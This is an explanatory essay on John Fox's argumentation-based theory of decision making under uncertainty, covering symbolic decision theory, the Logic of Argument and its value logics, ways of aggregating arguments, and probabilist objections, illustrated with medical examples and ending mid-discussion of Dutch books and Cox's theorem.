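# John Fox's argumentation-based theory of decision making under uncertainty

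## Why Fox looked for an alternative to probability and expected utility

John Fox (died 2021) was a cognitive scientist and one of the founders of medical artificial intelligence. With Paul Krause, Simon Parsons and other colleagues, he developed a theory of how a person or machine can make decisions under uncertainty. The decision maker constructs explicit arguments for and against each option and weighs them, using numbers only where good ones exist. The theory competes with an older and much better established one, in which the decision maker assigns a probability to everything uncertain and a value to every outcome, then picks the action with the best average result.

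Fox came to the subject from psychology. According to Wyatt's *Recollections of John Fox* (2022), he worked at Carnegie Mellon University after a Cambridge doctorate, with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI. In 1981 he persuaded the director of the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London to turn his programming group into a research unit, which he spent some 25 years building before moving to Oxford in 2007. His ideas about decision procedures grew out of a project at the unit in the late 1980s, the Oxford System of Medicine, a decision aid for general practitioners. In *The CREDO stack*, a retrospective on the whole programme, Fox traced its origins further back, to laboratory studies of how people decide. Those studies suggested to him that a qualitative account describes human decisions at least as well as the usual quantitative models.

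### Degrees of belief and expected utility

On the Bayesian view, which Fox spent much of his career arguing with, a probability is a degree of belief, a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Bayes' rule fixes how much belief in a hypothesis $H$ should change on learning evidence $E$:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)}$$

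In an invented clinic, one in five patients with stomach trouble has an ulcer. Pain after meals affects 80% of the patients with ulcers and 20% of the others. For a patient with this pain, the probability of an ulcer rises from 0.2 to (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5.

The doctor can prescribe a drug or wait. To choose, she also needs utilities, numbers for how good each outcome would be:

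| | Ulcer | No ulcer |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribe the drug | 90 | 70 |
| Wait | 30 | 100 |

The expected utility of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For the drug that is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 70 = 80, and for waiting 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 100 = 65, so she prescribes. Before she asked about the pain, the expected utilities were 74 for the drug and 86 for waiting. The drug has the higher expected utility whenever the probability of an ulcer is above one third, however far above.

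In his 1985 textbook *Making Decisions*, the statistician Dennis Lindley wrote that "there is essentially only one way to reach a decision sensibly", namely to quantify the uncertainties as probabilities and the consequences as utilities, and to take the decision with the greatest expected utility. Lindley (1977), in *The distinction between inference and decision*, had argued that this approach gives sensible results in practice and has a theoretical justification that starts from the problem of choosing under uncertainty. Lindley (1987), in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that probability could do anything the rival methods in AI could do, and do it better.

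Fox liked to quote Lindley's textbook, and along with the first passage he quoted a second, in which Lindley tells the reader to begin by carefully listing the possible actions but adds that "we can provide no scientific advice as to how this should be done". Fox thought that much of the skill in medicine lay in drawing up this list.

### Weak methods for ill-defined problems

Fox made an early version of the case in a short conference paper, *Strong & Weak Methods* (1985). He started from the premise that a statistical model simplifies the world, and that its conclusions hold only if the problem satisfies its assumptions, such as the common one that symptoms are independent of one another given the disease. He also assumed that doctors, scientists and robots keep running into problems whose structure nobody yet knows, so nobody can say whether the assumptions hold. One can then elaborate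 the model until it captures the peculiarities of the case, or switch to a method that assumes less. Fox chose the second option and wanted methods for handling uncertainty that were like the techniques AI researchers already called "weak methods".

Fox proposed replacing the single scale of probability with several everyday words, each with a logical definition. A proposition is *possible* if nothing violates a condition necessary for it. It is *plausible* if it is possible and an argument supports it, or the arguments for it are stronger than those against it. It is *probable*, in Fox's sense, if it is possible and at least one item of evidence favours it. For example, a physicist may find it plausible, on mathematical grounds alone, that undiscovered particles exist.

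Fox's scheme runs into difficulty when two diagnoses exclude each other and evidence favours both. Its rules then require a judgement that one is "more probable than" the other, which depends on some function that orders the evidence. Fox noted that this function need not be numerical, since one body of evidence might, for example, be shown to be an experimental artefact, but he conceded that the numerical functions were the best known. He also acknowledged that, although he had found no inconsistency in the scheme, he could not rule one out if someone extended it, and that he did not know whether the correctness of his distinctions was formally decidable.

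At this stage Fox presented his ideas as a supplement to probability. In *Three Arguments for Extending the Framework of Probability* (1985), he regretted that people had cast the debate as a rivalry and stated that none of his arguments challenged the classical methods.

### The three arguments of 2003

Fox took a sharper tone in *Probability, logic and the cognitive foundations of rational belief* (*Journal of Applied Logic*, 2003). He argued that conventional accounts of probability have serious shortcomings on three independent grounds: historical, practical and cognitive.

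The historical argument is that disputes over what probability means have gone on since the seventeenth century and show no sign of settling. Writers disagree about whether it describes chance events or the state of our knowledge, and whether it is objective or personal. *The origins of the treatment of uncertainty in clinical medicine* (Matthews, 2020) recounts how some saw the new mathematics as a panacea for medical uncertainty, and how bitter disputes soon followed. On Fox's reading, Bayesians end the quarrel by representing all uncertainty about a proposition with one number, treating logical truth and falsity as the end points 1 and 0 of the same scale, and letting personal probabilities obey the same theorems as objective ones. Fox admired the economy of this approach but thought that it ignored the different kinds of uncertainty without unifying them. English speakers distinguish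 the possible from the plausible, the presumable and the conceivable, and he suspected that they have reason to.

This argument is the weakest of the three. Most parties to the dispute accept much the same calculus and disagree about its interpretation, so the length of the dispute is poor evidence that the calculus fails. The richness of ordinary language is evidence of how people talk about doubt, and a Bayesian can reply that her theory is about how they ought to reason. Fox accepted that reply as legitimate, but he wanted a more general theory that would cover both.

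The practical argument concerns missing information. To do the ulcer calculation for a real patient, a doctor needs the frequency of each disease and of each symptom given each disease, and outside a few large epidemiological studies nobody knows these with any precision. Fox and Krause (1992) explained why in *Qualitative frameworks for decision support*. Reference books tend to call a symptom "typical" or "common" without giving a number. Collecting proper frequencies can take years, because it takes that long to see enough cases of the rare conditions, and figures from one clinic may not hold at the next. Utilities are a separate problem because there is no agreed scale for pain, distress or death. A patient may prefer a drug because it is cheap, painless and can be taken at home, even though she knows that surgery works more often.

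Fox and Krause added that precise numbers improve decisions less than people suppose. Their main evidence was a comparison that Fox had published with two colleagues in 1980, using the records of some 400 patients, each with one of five gastrointestinal conditions. One program applied Bayes' rule to the symptom data. The other used rules without numbers, such as "if the patient is elderly and has lost weight, then maybe cancer". Fox and Krause (1991) report in *Symbolic Decision Theory and Autonomous Systems* that both programs were right about 70% of the time, and that the rule-based program requested only half the available symptom data. They also cite a later simulation study by T. Chard, in which a symbolic and a probabilistic system disagreed only over uncommon diagnoses, with a prior probability of 3% or less. Such cases are few, but they matter clinically because a doctor can do great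 harm by missing a rare disease.

The result also weakens Fox's case, because if rough numbers are good enough for diagnosis, a Bayesian can use them too. The doctor in the example above only needs to know that the probability of an ulcer is more than about a third, not that it is 0.5.

The cognitive argument starts from what an autonomous agent has to do. Someone who uses decision theory in a hospital or a company can rely on a human analyst to define the decision, the options and the relevant information. An agent acting alone has no analyst, so it must notice for itself that a decision is needed, and then choose whether to attempt a diagnosis, make do with a risk assessment, go straight to treatment or refer the patient to someone with more experience. It must also reflect on its beliefs, because when circumstances change it has to work out which of them rested on assumptions that no longer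 hold, and it may have to explain itself to other agents. A probability of 0.5 doesn't show where it came from, so Fox concluded that the agent should store the reasons for its beliefs as objects that it can examine.

### Missing numbers and unframed decisions

Fox made two complaints about decision theory, and did not always keep them separate. The first is that the probabilities and utilities it needs are missing, and the second is that it applies only after somebody has framed the decision.

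Subjective probability is one answer to the complaint about numbers. If no one has measured how often a symptom goes with a disease, the doctor can use her own degree of belief, which is revealed by the bets she is willing to make. Fox and Krause thought this sidestepped the difficulty. They objected that the psychological processes behind such estimates are obscure, and psychologists have documented the errors people make in producing them. The statistician David Spiegelhalter gave a Bayesian reply in *Responses to "An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty"*, an exchange brought together by Clark, Baldwin and colleagues, to which Fox also contributed. An uncertain probability can have a probability distribution of its own, which is wide when little is known and which the system can revise as cases accumulate. This largely answers the complaint about probabilities, but it requires more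 modelling. It helps less with utilities, where the difficulty is often that the patient has no settled preference to report.

Subjective probability does not answer the complaint about framing, because a person can bet only on possibilities that someone has already specified. The doctor can say how strongly she believes the patient has an ulcer only after she has thought of ulcers, and whoever drew up the table of outcomes had already decided that two actions and two states of the patient were worth considering. She could add a column for "something else" and give it a probability, but she would not know what to prescribe for it.

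Decision theorists accept much of this. Hansson's introductory text *Decision Theory* (1994) reports a study of 25 decision processes in which finding and developing options dominated the work in 21. Decision theory, however, has dealt almost exclusively with the final evaluation and choice. Hansson calls this a serious indictment, though he points out that the choice is still what makes the process a decision. On the statistical side, Shafer (1987) argued in *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* that a probability argument requires design as well as numbers, and that the real challenge for AI was to build systems that could design such arguments.

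As Shafer's remedy shows, the framing complaint establishes that expected utility is incomplete, but not that it is wrong about the part it covers. A machine could generate its own options by some other means and then use Lindley's method to choose among them. Fox allowed for this in his 2003 article, which counts both Bayes' rule and expected utility among the possible ways of combining arguments. *An approach to Decision Making based on Dynamic Argumentation Systems* (2019) similarly credits him with the view that anyone who builds a decision model on argumentation needs to relate it formally to classical decision theory.

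### Symbolic decision theory and its sources

Fox called his own procedure symbolic decision theory. In its four steps, the decision maker reasons from its beliefs about the situation to a goal, generates options that might meet the goal, constructs arguments for and against each option, and aggregates the arguments into an order of preference. An argument consists of a claim, its grounds (the facts and rules that led to it), and a sign showing whether the argument supports or opposes the claim. After the ranking comes commitment, the adoption of a belief or a plan.

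Fox and Krause illustrated the procedure in 1992 with a young patient, Fred Smith, who has stomach pain after meals and is losing weight. The goal is to explain the symptoms. Medical knowledge suggests gastric cancer or a gastric ulcer, so a decision is needed. Fred's youth is an argument against both and for a duodenal ulcer, which is more common in the young and is now added as a candidate. His normal appetite is an argument against cancer. After an endoscopy finds nothing, the system concludes that he has no organic disease, and he gets antacids.

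Fox wanted to capture how aור diagnosis such as duodenal ulcer can be added partway through a decision, which an expected-utility table drawn up at the start would have missed. But the system can add it because somebody had already put duodenal ulcers and their link with age into the knowledge base. The procedure moves the work of framing from the individual decision to the general knowledge behind it. That is a real gain if the same knowledge serves thousands of patients, but the system cannot propose a disease that the knowledge base lacks, and neither can Lindley's.

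Fox took the idea that arguments can be good without being proofs from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In *The Uses of Argument*, Toulmin asked why formal logic and probability have so little bearing on everyday dispute, and he set out his own scheme. His example is the claim that Harry is a British subject. The datum is that Harry was born in Bermuda. The warrant connecting datum and claim is the general rule that people born there are British subjects, and its backing is the relevant Acts of Parliament. The claim carries the qualifier "presumably" because there may be a rebuttal, such as that both of Harry's parents were aliens or that he has become an American. Fox found the same features in medicine, where a doctor often has reasons both to believe and to doubt the same thing. However, Toulmin did not say how to construct such arguments mechanically or how to weigh several of them against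 each other, and he left readers to interpret "presumably" by their own sense of the word.

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes took "probability", in its most basic sense, to refer to a logical relation between two sets of propositions, so that a diagnosis is probable only in relation to some body of evidence. He used "argument" for the step from knowledge of one proposition to knowledge about another. Fox thought this was close to his own position, and believed that eighty years of work in logic and computing now made it possible to go further and give a formal account of arguments and the knowledge they draw on. Symbolic decision theory did not yet contain such an account. Fox later described the theory as informal, with unclear properties and limitations, and he and his colleagues developed the Logic of Argument to formalize it.

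## How the Logic of Argument constructs arguments about beliefs and actions

The Logic of Argument, or LA, is a small set of rules for building arguments out of a database of facts and general rules. It starts from ordinary proof. A proof leads from premises to a conclusion, and if the premises are true then so is the conclusion, so a mathematician who has one proof of a theorem does not need a second. An argument in LA need not be conclusive, so Fox and Parsons, in *Arguing about beliefs and actions* (1998), write it as a triple that keeps the grounds and the sign attached to the claim:

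$$(\text{claim} : \text{grounds} : \text{sign})$$

Suppose the database contains the fact that a patient has lost weight, labelled $a_1$, and the rule that weight loss suggests cancer, labelled $r_1$. LA then yields the argument (cancer : {$a_1$, $r_1$} : +). The + means only that the argument supports the conclusion that the patient has cancer, whereas in classical logic the same step would prove it. Parsons and Fox, in *Argumentation and decision making*, call an argument a tentative proof, which can fail if there are strong enough arguments against its claim. A program therefore has to find every distinct argument about cancer before it aggregates them, since the next one may oppose the claim. If the patient's weight turns out to have been measured on a faulty scale, the program can use the label $a_1$ to find every conclusion that relied on it.

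### The rules for "and" and "if-then"

Krause, Ambler and colleagues (1995) set out LA's syntax (the rules for well-formed expressions) and proof theory (the rules for deriving new arguments from old ones) in *A Logic of Argumentation for Reasoning under Uncertainty*. They also outlined a semantics, a mathematical account of what arguments are, and made aggregation part of the logic.

The rule for introducing "and" takes an argument for $p$ and an argument for $q$:

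$$\frac{(p : G : s) \qquad (q : H : t)}{(p \wedge q \,:\, G \cup H \,:\, s \bullet t)}$$

Anyone who has the two arguments above the line may construct the one below it. Its grounds are the union of the two sets of grounds, so nothing drops out of the record, and the function $\bullet$ combines the two signs. The rule for using an "if-then" statement has the same shape:

$$\frac{(p : G : s) \qquad (p \rightarrow q : H : t)}{(q \,:\, G \cup H \,:\, s \bullet t)}$$

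The definition of $\bullet$ depends on the signs in use and can differ between the two rules. In the simplest version with two signs, + for support and ++ for certainty, the result is ++ if both inputs are ++ and + otherwise, so an argument is only as strong as its weakest step.

Fox, Krause and Elvang-Gøransson (1993), in *Argumentation as a General Framework for Uncertain Reasoning*, give the example of a doctor who suspects cancer because the patient is elderly and has recently lost weight, a classic presentation of advanced cancer. Let $a_1$ be the weight loss and $a_2$ the patient's age, both with sign ++. The "and" rule gives (elderly and lost weight : {$a_1$, $a_2$} : ++). The generalization that links these facts to cancer, $r_2$, has only the sign +, so the "if-then" rule gives (cancer : {$a_1$, $a_2$, $r_2$} : +).

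LA also has rules for splitting "$p$ and $q$" into its parts and for deriving a new "if-then" statement. To derive an "if-then" statement, the reasoner adds $p$ as an assumption with no grounds, derives $q$, and concludes "if $p$ then $q$" on the grounds used in the derivation. For example, from "polyps may lead to cancer" and "cancer may lead to death", the reasoner can derive "polyps may lead to death" without referring to a particular patient.

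Ambler (1996), in *A categorical approach to the semantics of argumentation*, completed the semantics. Truth values can't distinguish two different arguments for the same claim, so he turned to category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects and the arrows between them, and treated arguments as arrows. An arrow from weight loss to cancer and another from cancer to death compose into a single arrow, just as the "if-then" rule chains arguments together. Several arrows can connect the same two propositions, and Ambler's construction allows a reasoner to combine them, though repeating an argument adds nothing. He wanted to justify the kind of argument that the Oxford System of Medicine was already using. He also related his account to Dempster-Shafer theory, in which evidence can support a claim without the remaining belief going to its negation. The semantics is good evidence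 that the rules are consistent with one another, but a doctor can't use it to work out how much to believe a claim supported by a single +.

### Dictionaries of signs

A dictionary is the set of signs that a given version of LA uses. Fox and his colleagues mostly worked with four symbolic ones:

| Dictionary | Signs | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | + | The argument supports the claim, by an unknown amount |
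| Bounded generic | +, ++ | As above, with ++ for an argument that confirms the claim |
| Delta | +, - | The argument raises or lowers confidence, by an unknown amount |
| Bounded delta | ++, +, -, -- | As above, with ++ for confirming and -- for excluding the claim |

A confirming argument leaves no room for doubt on its own grounds, but an argument from other grounds may still contradict it.

A dictionary's signs can also be numbers, such as probabilities between 0 and 1 or certainty factors between -1 and 1, like those in the early medical program MYCIN. In one numerical version, Fox and colleagues let $\bullet$ be multiplication. If a doctor has confidence 0.9 in a fact and 0.7 in the rule she applies to it, the argument gets 0.63, which they interpret as a lower bound on confidence in the conclusion.

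Fox and Parsons offer an optional conversion that turns an argument against a claim into an argument for its negation. For example, a patient's youth is an argument against cancer, (cancer : young : -), and the conversion makes it also an argument for the absence of cancer. This is valid if the signs stand for changes in probability, because whatever lowers the probability of a claim raises that of its negation. It is invalid under some other interpretations, including one that uses Dempster-Shafer belief functions, where a reason to doubt a diagnosis need not be a reason to believe that it is wrong.

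LA is therefore a family of logics. To define one of them, a designer has to choose a dictionary of signs and specify what the signs, "and", and "if-then" mean. Nobody can check whether the rules for combining signs are correct until these choices are made. Fox and Parsons acknowledge that the choices allow "a bewildering variety" of versions. This flexibility suited their aim of accommodating many approaches to uncertainty in one framework, but it also means that LA alone determines very little about how much weight to give evidence.

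### Conflicting arguments about a tumour cell

The 1993 paper by Fox and colleagues includes a small database that contradicts itself. Normal cells stop growing at some point, and tumour cells do not:

| Label | Fact or rule | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | If something is a cell, its growth is limited | + |
| t1 | If something is a tumour cell, it is a cell | ++ |
| t2 | If something is a tumour cell, its growth is not limited | ++ |
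| f1 | This is a tumour cell | ++ |

Combining f1 and t1 gives the conclusion that this is a cell, with sign ++. Applying c1 to that conclusion gives the first argument, (growth limited : {f1, t1, c1} : +). Fox and colleagues list its grounds as {c1, t1}, but the derivation also depends on f1, because without it the database contains no tumour cell. The second argument, (growth not limited : {f1, t2} : ++), follows from f1 and t2 in one step.

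In classical logic, any claim can be proved from a contradiction. Suppose someone accepts both that the cell's growth is limited and that it is not. From the first claim, it follows that either the cell's growth is limited or the moon is made of cheese. Since she also accepts that the cell's growth is not limited, she has to conclude that the moon is made of cheese.

The 1993 version of LA uses the "and" and "if-then" part of minimal logic, a weaker system with no rule leading from a contradiction to an arbitrary claim. It treats "not $p$" as shorthand for "if $p$, then a contradiction", so the two arguments about the cell combine into an argument for a contradiction, with grounds {f1, t1, t2, c1}, but the claim about the moon does not follow. However, an argument for a contradiction still produces an argument for every negated claim. For example, it produces one for "if the patient has diabetes,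 then a contradiction", which means that she does not have diabetes. The basic rules of the 1998 version do not mention negation, so the conflict produces no further arguments there.

Elvang-Gøransson, Krause and Fox (1993), in *Dialectic reasoning with inconsistent information*, kept all of classical logic, including the rule that anything follows from a contradiction, and used the labels to identify arguments with inconsistent grounds. One of their databases contains $p$ (f1), not $p$ (f4) and an unrelated fact $s$ (f3). The reasoner can derive "not $s$" from the first two, but it can discount that argument because its grounds, {f1, f4}, contradict each other. The argument for $s$ rests on f3 alone and is unaffected. The drawback is that a program must check whether each set of grounds is consistent, which can take a lot of computation.

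Fox and colleagues considered it an advantage that LA could hold contradictory arguments, since medical opinions often flatly contradict each other and science progresses through competing theories. The tumour cell example is a mild case of contradiction. Rule c1 is a generalization with an exception, which a careful author could have written into the rule, though with LA she doesn't have to think of every exception in advance. A probabilist would see no contradiction here, because nearly all cells can have limited growth even if no tumour cell does.

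### Logics of value and expected value

LA deals with what is the case, but a doctor also has to decide what to do. Fox and Parsons considered an argument for chemotherapy: cancer is intolerable and should be eradicated, it consists of uncontrolled cell growth, certain chemicals kill cancer cells, so doctors should give them to cancer patients. They noticed that writing this as (give chemotherapy : $G$ : +) would give "support" two meanings. When symptoms support a diagnosis of cancer, the argument is a proof that might be wrong, and a biopsy might settle the matter. When a patient's condition supports surgery, there may be nothing left to find out, and the argument depends on the value judgement that an intolerable state of affairs ought not to continue.

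They therefore divided the reasoning among three logics. LA provides an argument that an action $A$ will lead to a condition $C$. The logic of value, LV, provides an argument that $C$ is good or bad. The logic of expected value, LEV, combines the two into an argument about what $A$ is worth:

$$\begin{array}{ll}
\text{LA} & (A \rightarrow C : G : +)\\
\text{LV} & (C : H : +)\\
\text{LEV} & (A : G \cup H : +)
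\end{array}$$

Every argument in LV goes back to basic value arguments such as (health : va : +), in which "va" labels the justification. Fox and Parsons had no theory of where values come from, but they required a justification, even if it ended in "because I say so" or "because the law says so". In an earlier paper, *On using arguments for reasoning about actions and values* (1997), they ruled out arguing directly from "the patient has cancer" and "surgery prevents cancer" to "we should operate", because neither premise gives cancer a value.

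LV uses the signs ++, +, - and --, where -- marks an intolerable condition. The sign ++ is harder to interpret, since it is not obvious that a bank balance, for example, could ever be as good as possible. Fox and Parsons defined a maximally desirable condition as the absence of an intolerable one, so if loss of life is --, staying alive is ++.

If LA yields contradictory conclusions, as it does about the tumour cell, there must be a mistake somewhere that more evidence could reveal, because the world is consistent. But two people can disagree about values without either being mistaken. Fox and Parsons give the example of euthanasia, where an absolute prohibition on killing may conflict with the argument that a loved one's pain is intolerable. When the same condition is both ++ and --, LV marks a conflict and gives no overall value. Someone then has to bring in further considerations, such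 as how allowing exceptions would affect society.

To find the sign of an argument in LEV, the decision maker looks up the belief sign and the value sign in this table:

| Belief in the outcome | Value ++ | Value + | Value - | Value -- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ++ | ++ | + | - | -- |
| + | + | + | - | - |

An outcome that is certain keeps its full value, while an uncertain one cannot have an extreme expected value. The table roughly corresponds to multiplying a utility by a probability, but it loses a lot of information. For example, it gives the same sign, -, to a possible death and to a mild headache that is certain to occur.

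### From polyps to surgery

This loss of information matters in Fox and Parsons' main example, a patient with polyps in the colon that are benign but could become cancerous:

| Label | Claim | Grounds | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | The patient has colonic polyps | G1 | ++ |
| e2 | Polyps may lead to cancer | G2 | + |
| e3 | Cancer may lead to loss of life | G3 | + |
| v1 | Avoiding loss of life is maximally desirable | av | ++ |
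| e4 | Surgery prevents the polyps from becoming cancer | G4 | ++ |
| ev1 | Surgery has positive expected value | e1, e2, e3, e4, v1 | + |
| e5 | Surgery has a side-effect | G5 | ++ |
| v2 | Avoiding the side-effect is desirable | av | + |
| ev2 | Not operating has positive expected value | e5, v2 | + |
| p1 | The side-effect is preferable to loss of life | v1, v2 | ++ |
| p2 | Surgery is preferable to no surgery | ev1, ev2, p1 | ++ |
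| c1 | No argument vetoes surgery | closure | ++ |
| a1 | Commit to surgery | p2, c1 | ++ |

The arguments labelled "e" belong to LA, those labelled "v" to LV, and those labelled "ev" to LEV. The argument for surgery is only a +, although it concerns saving a life, because e2 and e3 are uncertain. The argument against surgery is also a +, because its side-effect is certain but only moderately bad, so the expected values are tied. The comparison of the side-effect with death in p1 breaks the tie.

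But p1 doesn't depend on how likely the death is. Almost any side-effect is preferable to death, so the same reasoning would justify an operation to prevent a one-in-a-million cancer. In the ulcer example, the doctor prescribed the drug only if the probability of an ulcer was above a third, but this argument has no such threshold. A doctor could add an argument that the risk is too small to justify surgery, but she would need some idea of the size of the risk to construct it.

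The last two steps concern when to stop deliberating and commit to an action. The next argument could show that the preferred action would be disastrous, so Fox and Parsons required a safety argument before commitment. The decision maker might show that no available source of information could change which action is best, or that the harm from waiting would outweigh the benefit of further enquiry. Following the philosopher John Pollock, they warned that it may be computationally very hard to check that no relevant arguments remain.

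### The missing link between actions and effects

Fox and Parsons presented the polyps example informally, and their formal rules do not cover all of it. The main gap is the link between an action and its effects. In e4, they wrote that surgery leads to "not (if polyps, then cancer)". In classical logic, that formula means that the patient has polyps and does not have cancer, but surgery removes the polyps. They needed a connective meaning "doing this brings about that", and rules for reasoning back from a desired effect to an action. They left this for future work because formal theories of action are notoriously difficult, and defined LEV only for the values of states.

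In their one fully worked example, Parsons had to choose between concentrating on research and concentrating on teaching. They avoided the problem by entering both options in the database as facts with sign ++, as if he had already done both. Teaching was certain to make him a good tutor and bring him a senior university job, while research might lead to good research and a job in industry. Both jobs were rated ++, so teaching came out at ++ and research at +.

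Side-effects can also deadlock the reasoning. In the 1997 paper, Fox and Parsons discuss a rise in income tax to pay for public services. It raises revenue, but may also discourage work and so reduce revenue. Deciding which effect is larger requires estimates of the amounts, which the symbolic signs don't provide. LV and LEV, the logics meant to turn LA's conclusions into decisions, were also on much weaker ground than LA. They had no proofs of soundness or completeness at this stage, although Fox and Parsons expected these to be fairly easy to obtain.

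### Dung's abstract argumentation

Most later work on argumentation in AI follows a different approach, which Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. As Prakken recounts in *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation*, Dung left open what arguments consist of. His framework has only a set of arguments and a relation specifying which attack which. A set of arguments is admissible if none of its members attack each other and the set defends each member by attacking every argument that attacks that member.

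If the two arguments about the tumour cell attack each other, each can defend itself, so there are two largest admissible sets, and the most cautious of Dung's definitions accepts neither argument. If the ++ argument attacks the + argument but not vice versa, only "growth not limited" is accepted. Dung's method is well suited to long chains of attack and counter-attack. However, a doctor weighing up a diagnosis usually wants to count three independent symptoms of cancer as better support than one, and the basic form of the method does not do this.

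Knowing which arguments survive attack isn't enough to choose an option, so *An approach to Decision Making based on Dynamic Argumentation Systems* adds decision rules and a strict ranking of the decision maker's criteria to Dung's framework. In its example, a robot choosing which of three boxes to carry to a store prefers boxes near itself, then boxes near the store, then small boxes. It picks the box nearest to itself, even though another is closer to the store.

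## Weighing the arguments, and the objections from probability theory

The Logic of Argument often produces several arguments about the same claim, some for it and some against. Aggregation combines them into an overall assessment so the decision maker can rank the options. Fox and his colleagues never settled on a single method. Their rules include counting the arguments, adding up their weights, and applying a formula that Jacob Bernoulli published in 1713.

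### Counting, weights and Bernoulli's rule

Fox and colleagues defined a version of counting for the signs + and ++ in which a single ++ argument for a claim is conclusive and gives the claim a score of ++. Otherwise, the claim's score is the number of arguments for it. In the tumour cell example, "growth limited" scores 1 and "growth not limited" scores ++. This version ignores arguments against a claim, so a program that uses them has to count each side separately and compare the totals. CAPSULE, a program that advises general practitioners on prescribing, ranks drugs by the ratio of pros to cons. Subtracting the cons from the pros can give a different ranking. A drug with two arguments for and one against has a higher ratio than a drug with six for and four against (2 compared with 1.5), but a smaller difference (1 compared with 2).

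RAGs (Risk Assessment in Genetics) is a program that assesses whether a woman's family history suggests that she carries a gene for breast cancer. As Fox describes it, each rule has a weight of 1, 2 or 3, for low, medium or high significance. One rule applies if at least two of her first-degree relatives were diagnosed with breast cancer before 40. The program adds up the weights of the rules that apply and uses the total to classify her risk as normal, moderately elevated or high.

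Bernoulli's rule is for confidence values between 0 and 1. Fox and colleagues applied it to two arguments that an elderly patient with weight loss has cancer, with values of 0.7 and 0.5 that they chose arbitrarily:

$$0.7 + 0.5 - (0.7 \times 0.5) = 0.85$$

The claim has no support only if both arguments fail. If they fail independently, the probability of that is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

Fox defended counting arguments by appealing to the principle of insufficient reason, which says that an agent with no reason to have more confidence in one hypothesis than another may give them equal confidence. He extended this to arguments, so if nobody knows how strong the arguments are, three for one diagnosis outweigh two for another. Fox credited the principle to Keynes, but it is older, and Keynes was one of its critics. Keynes renamed it the principle of indifference and showed that it leads to contradictions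 when people divide up the possibilities in different ways. Counting arguments has the same problem. The author of a medical database can write "elderly and has lost weight" as one rule or two, which gives cancer one argument or two, and the principle gives her no basis for choosing.

### Arguments of different strengths

Counting also fails when some arguments are much stronger than others. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, two supporting arguments have likelihood ratios of 2, and one opposing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1/20. If the three pieces of evidence are independent given the claim and given its negation, the odds become

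$$1 \times 2 \times 2 \times \tfrac{1}{20} = 0.2$$

which is a probability of one in six. Counting favours the claim by two to one.

Fox would reply that the principle of insufficient reason no longer applies, because in this case the strengths of the arguments are known. His framework allows a designer to use them, and adding weights can give the same answer as Bayes' rule, because multiplying likelihood ratios is equivalent to adding their logarithms. In base 2, these logarithms are +1, +1 and about -4.3. A scale like the one in RAGs, extended to opposing arguments, would have a minimum of -3. Adding weights on that scale would still give the right verdict here, but one more weak supporting argument would produce a tie, although the true odds would be only 0.4.

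This reply works less well if the designer has used + for arguments whose strengths obviously differ. Hahn and Oaksford's *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (2006) compares the argument that a drug is safe because tests found no toxic effects with the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Both argue from an absence of evidence, but the first can be a good argument if the tests were good. Suppose the drug has an even chance of being toxic and the tests never give false alarms. A negative result would get a + whether the tests detect 90% of toxic drugs or only 10%, but it would raise the probability that the drug is safe to 91% in the first case and 53% in the second.

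Counting arguments also leaves out how common each disease is. Fox included this by adding another argument, for example that a 20-year-old is unlikely to have a peptic ulcer because the condition is very rare in people under 50. But that counts as only one argument, however rare the disease is. This may be why the symbolic and probabilistic systems in Chard's simulation disagreed only over uncommon diagnoses.

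### Arguments that share their evidence

The 0.85 given by Bernoulli's rule is correct only if the two arguments are independent. If the second argument restates the first, for example because one doctor's letter quotes another's, the answer should stay at 0.7. If nobody knows how the arguments are related, the answer could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.

Fox can reply that the grounds show when arguments overlap. Suppose two arguments for cancer depend on the same fact, which the doctor accepts with confidence 0.9, and on different rules with values of 0.7 and 0.5. Multiplying the values within each argument gives 0.63 and 0.45, which Bernoulli's rule combines into about 0.80. But the shared label shows that both arguments fail if the fact is wrong. If the rules fail independently, they combine to 0.85, and the right answer is 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77. Krause and colleagues worked out a version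 of the example that takes such dependencies into account.

The grounds can only show an overlap that somebody has recorded, though. Two blood tests may be abnormal for the same unknown reason and still have different labels. A Bayesian has the same problem, because she also has to specify which pieces of evidence depend on each other, but her method makes the assumption harder to overlook. Fox and Parsons argue that aggregation can ignore the grounds when the signs are symbolic, because the signs are too coarse for such interactions to matter. That is true if the result is only a sign, since + combined with + is still +, but not if arguments are counted, because a restated argument is then counted twice.

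### Rare outcomes with high stakes

A similar problem arises with values. Suppose an action has a 0.9 chance of a small benefit, worth +1, and a 0.1 chance of a disaster, worth -100. Its expected value is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-100) = -9.1$$

LEV gives any uncertain bad outcome a single -, even a disaster the decision maker marks as intolerable, so there is one argument for the action and one against. Breaking the tie as Fox and Parsons did in the polyps example would rule out the action however unlikely the disaster was, although the action is worth taking if the probability of disaster is below 1 in 101.

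Fox could again point out that his framework allows numbers. This is a good defence of the framework, but it does not justify doing without numbers when the options include small chances of great harm, as they often do in medicine.

### Dutch books and Cox's theorem

Some probabilists go further and argue that any rule that conflicts with probability is irrational. Lindley warned, in a textbook passage that Fox liked to quote, that people who depart from expected utility risk following procedures that are "demonstrably absurd". Peter Cheeseman, an AI researcher, argued in *In Defense of Probability* (1985) that probability was sufficient for reasoning under uncertainty and that AI's many alternatives were unnecessary. He and Lindley were writing about these alternatives in general, before Fox and his colleagues published the Logic of Argument. Spiegelhalter was replying to a survey of AI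 methods by Alessandro Saffiotti, and Hahn and Oaksford likewise address theorists of argument in general.

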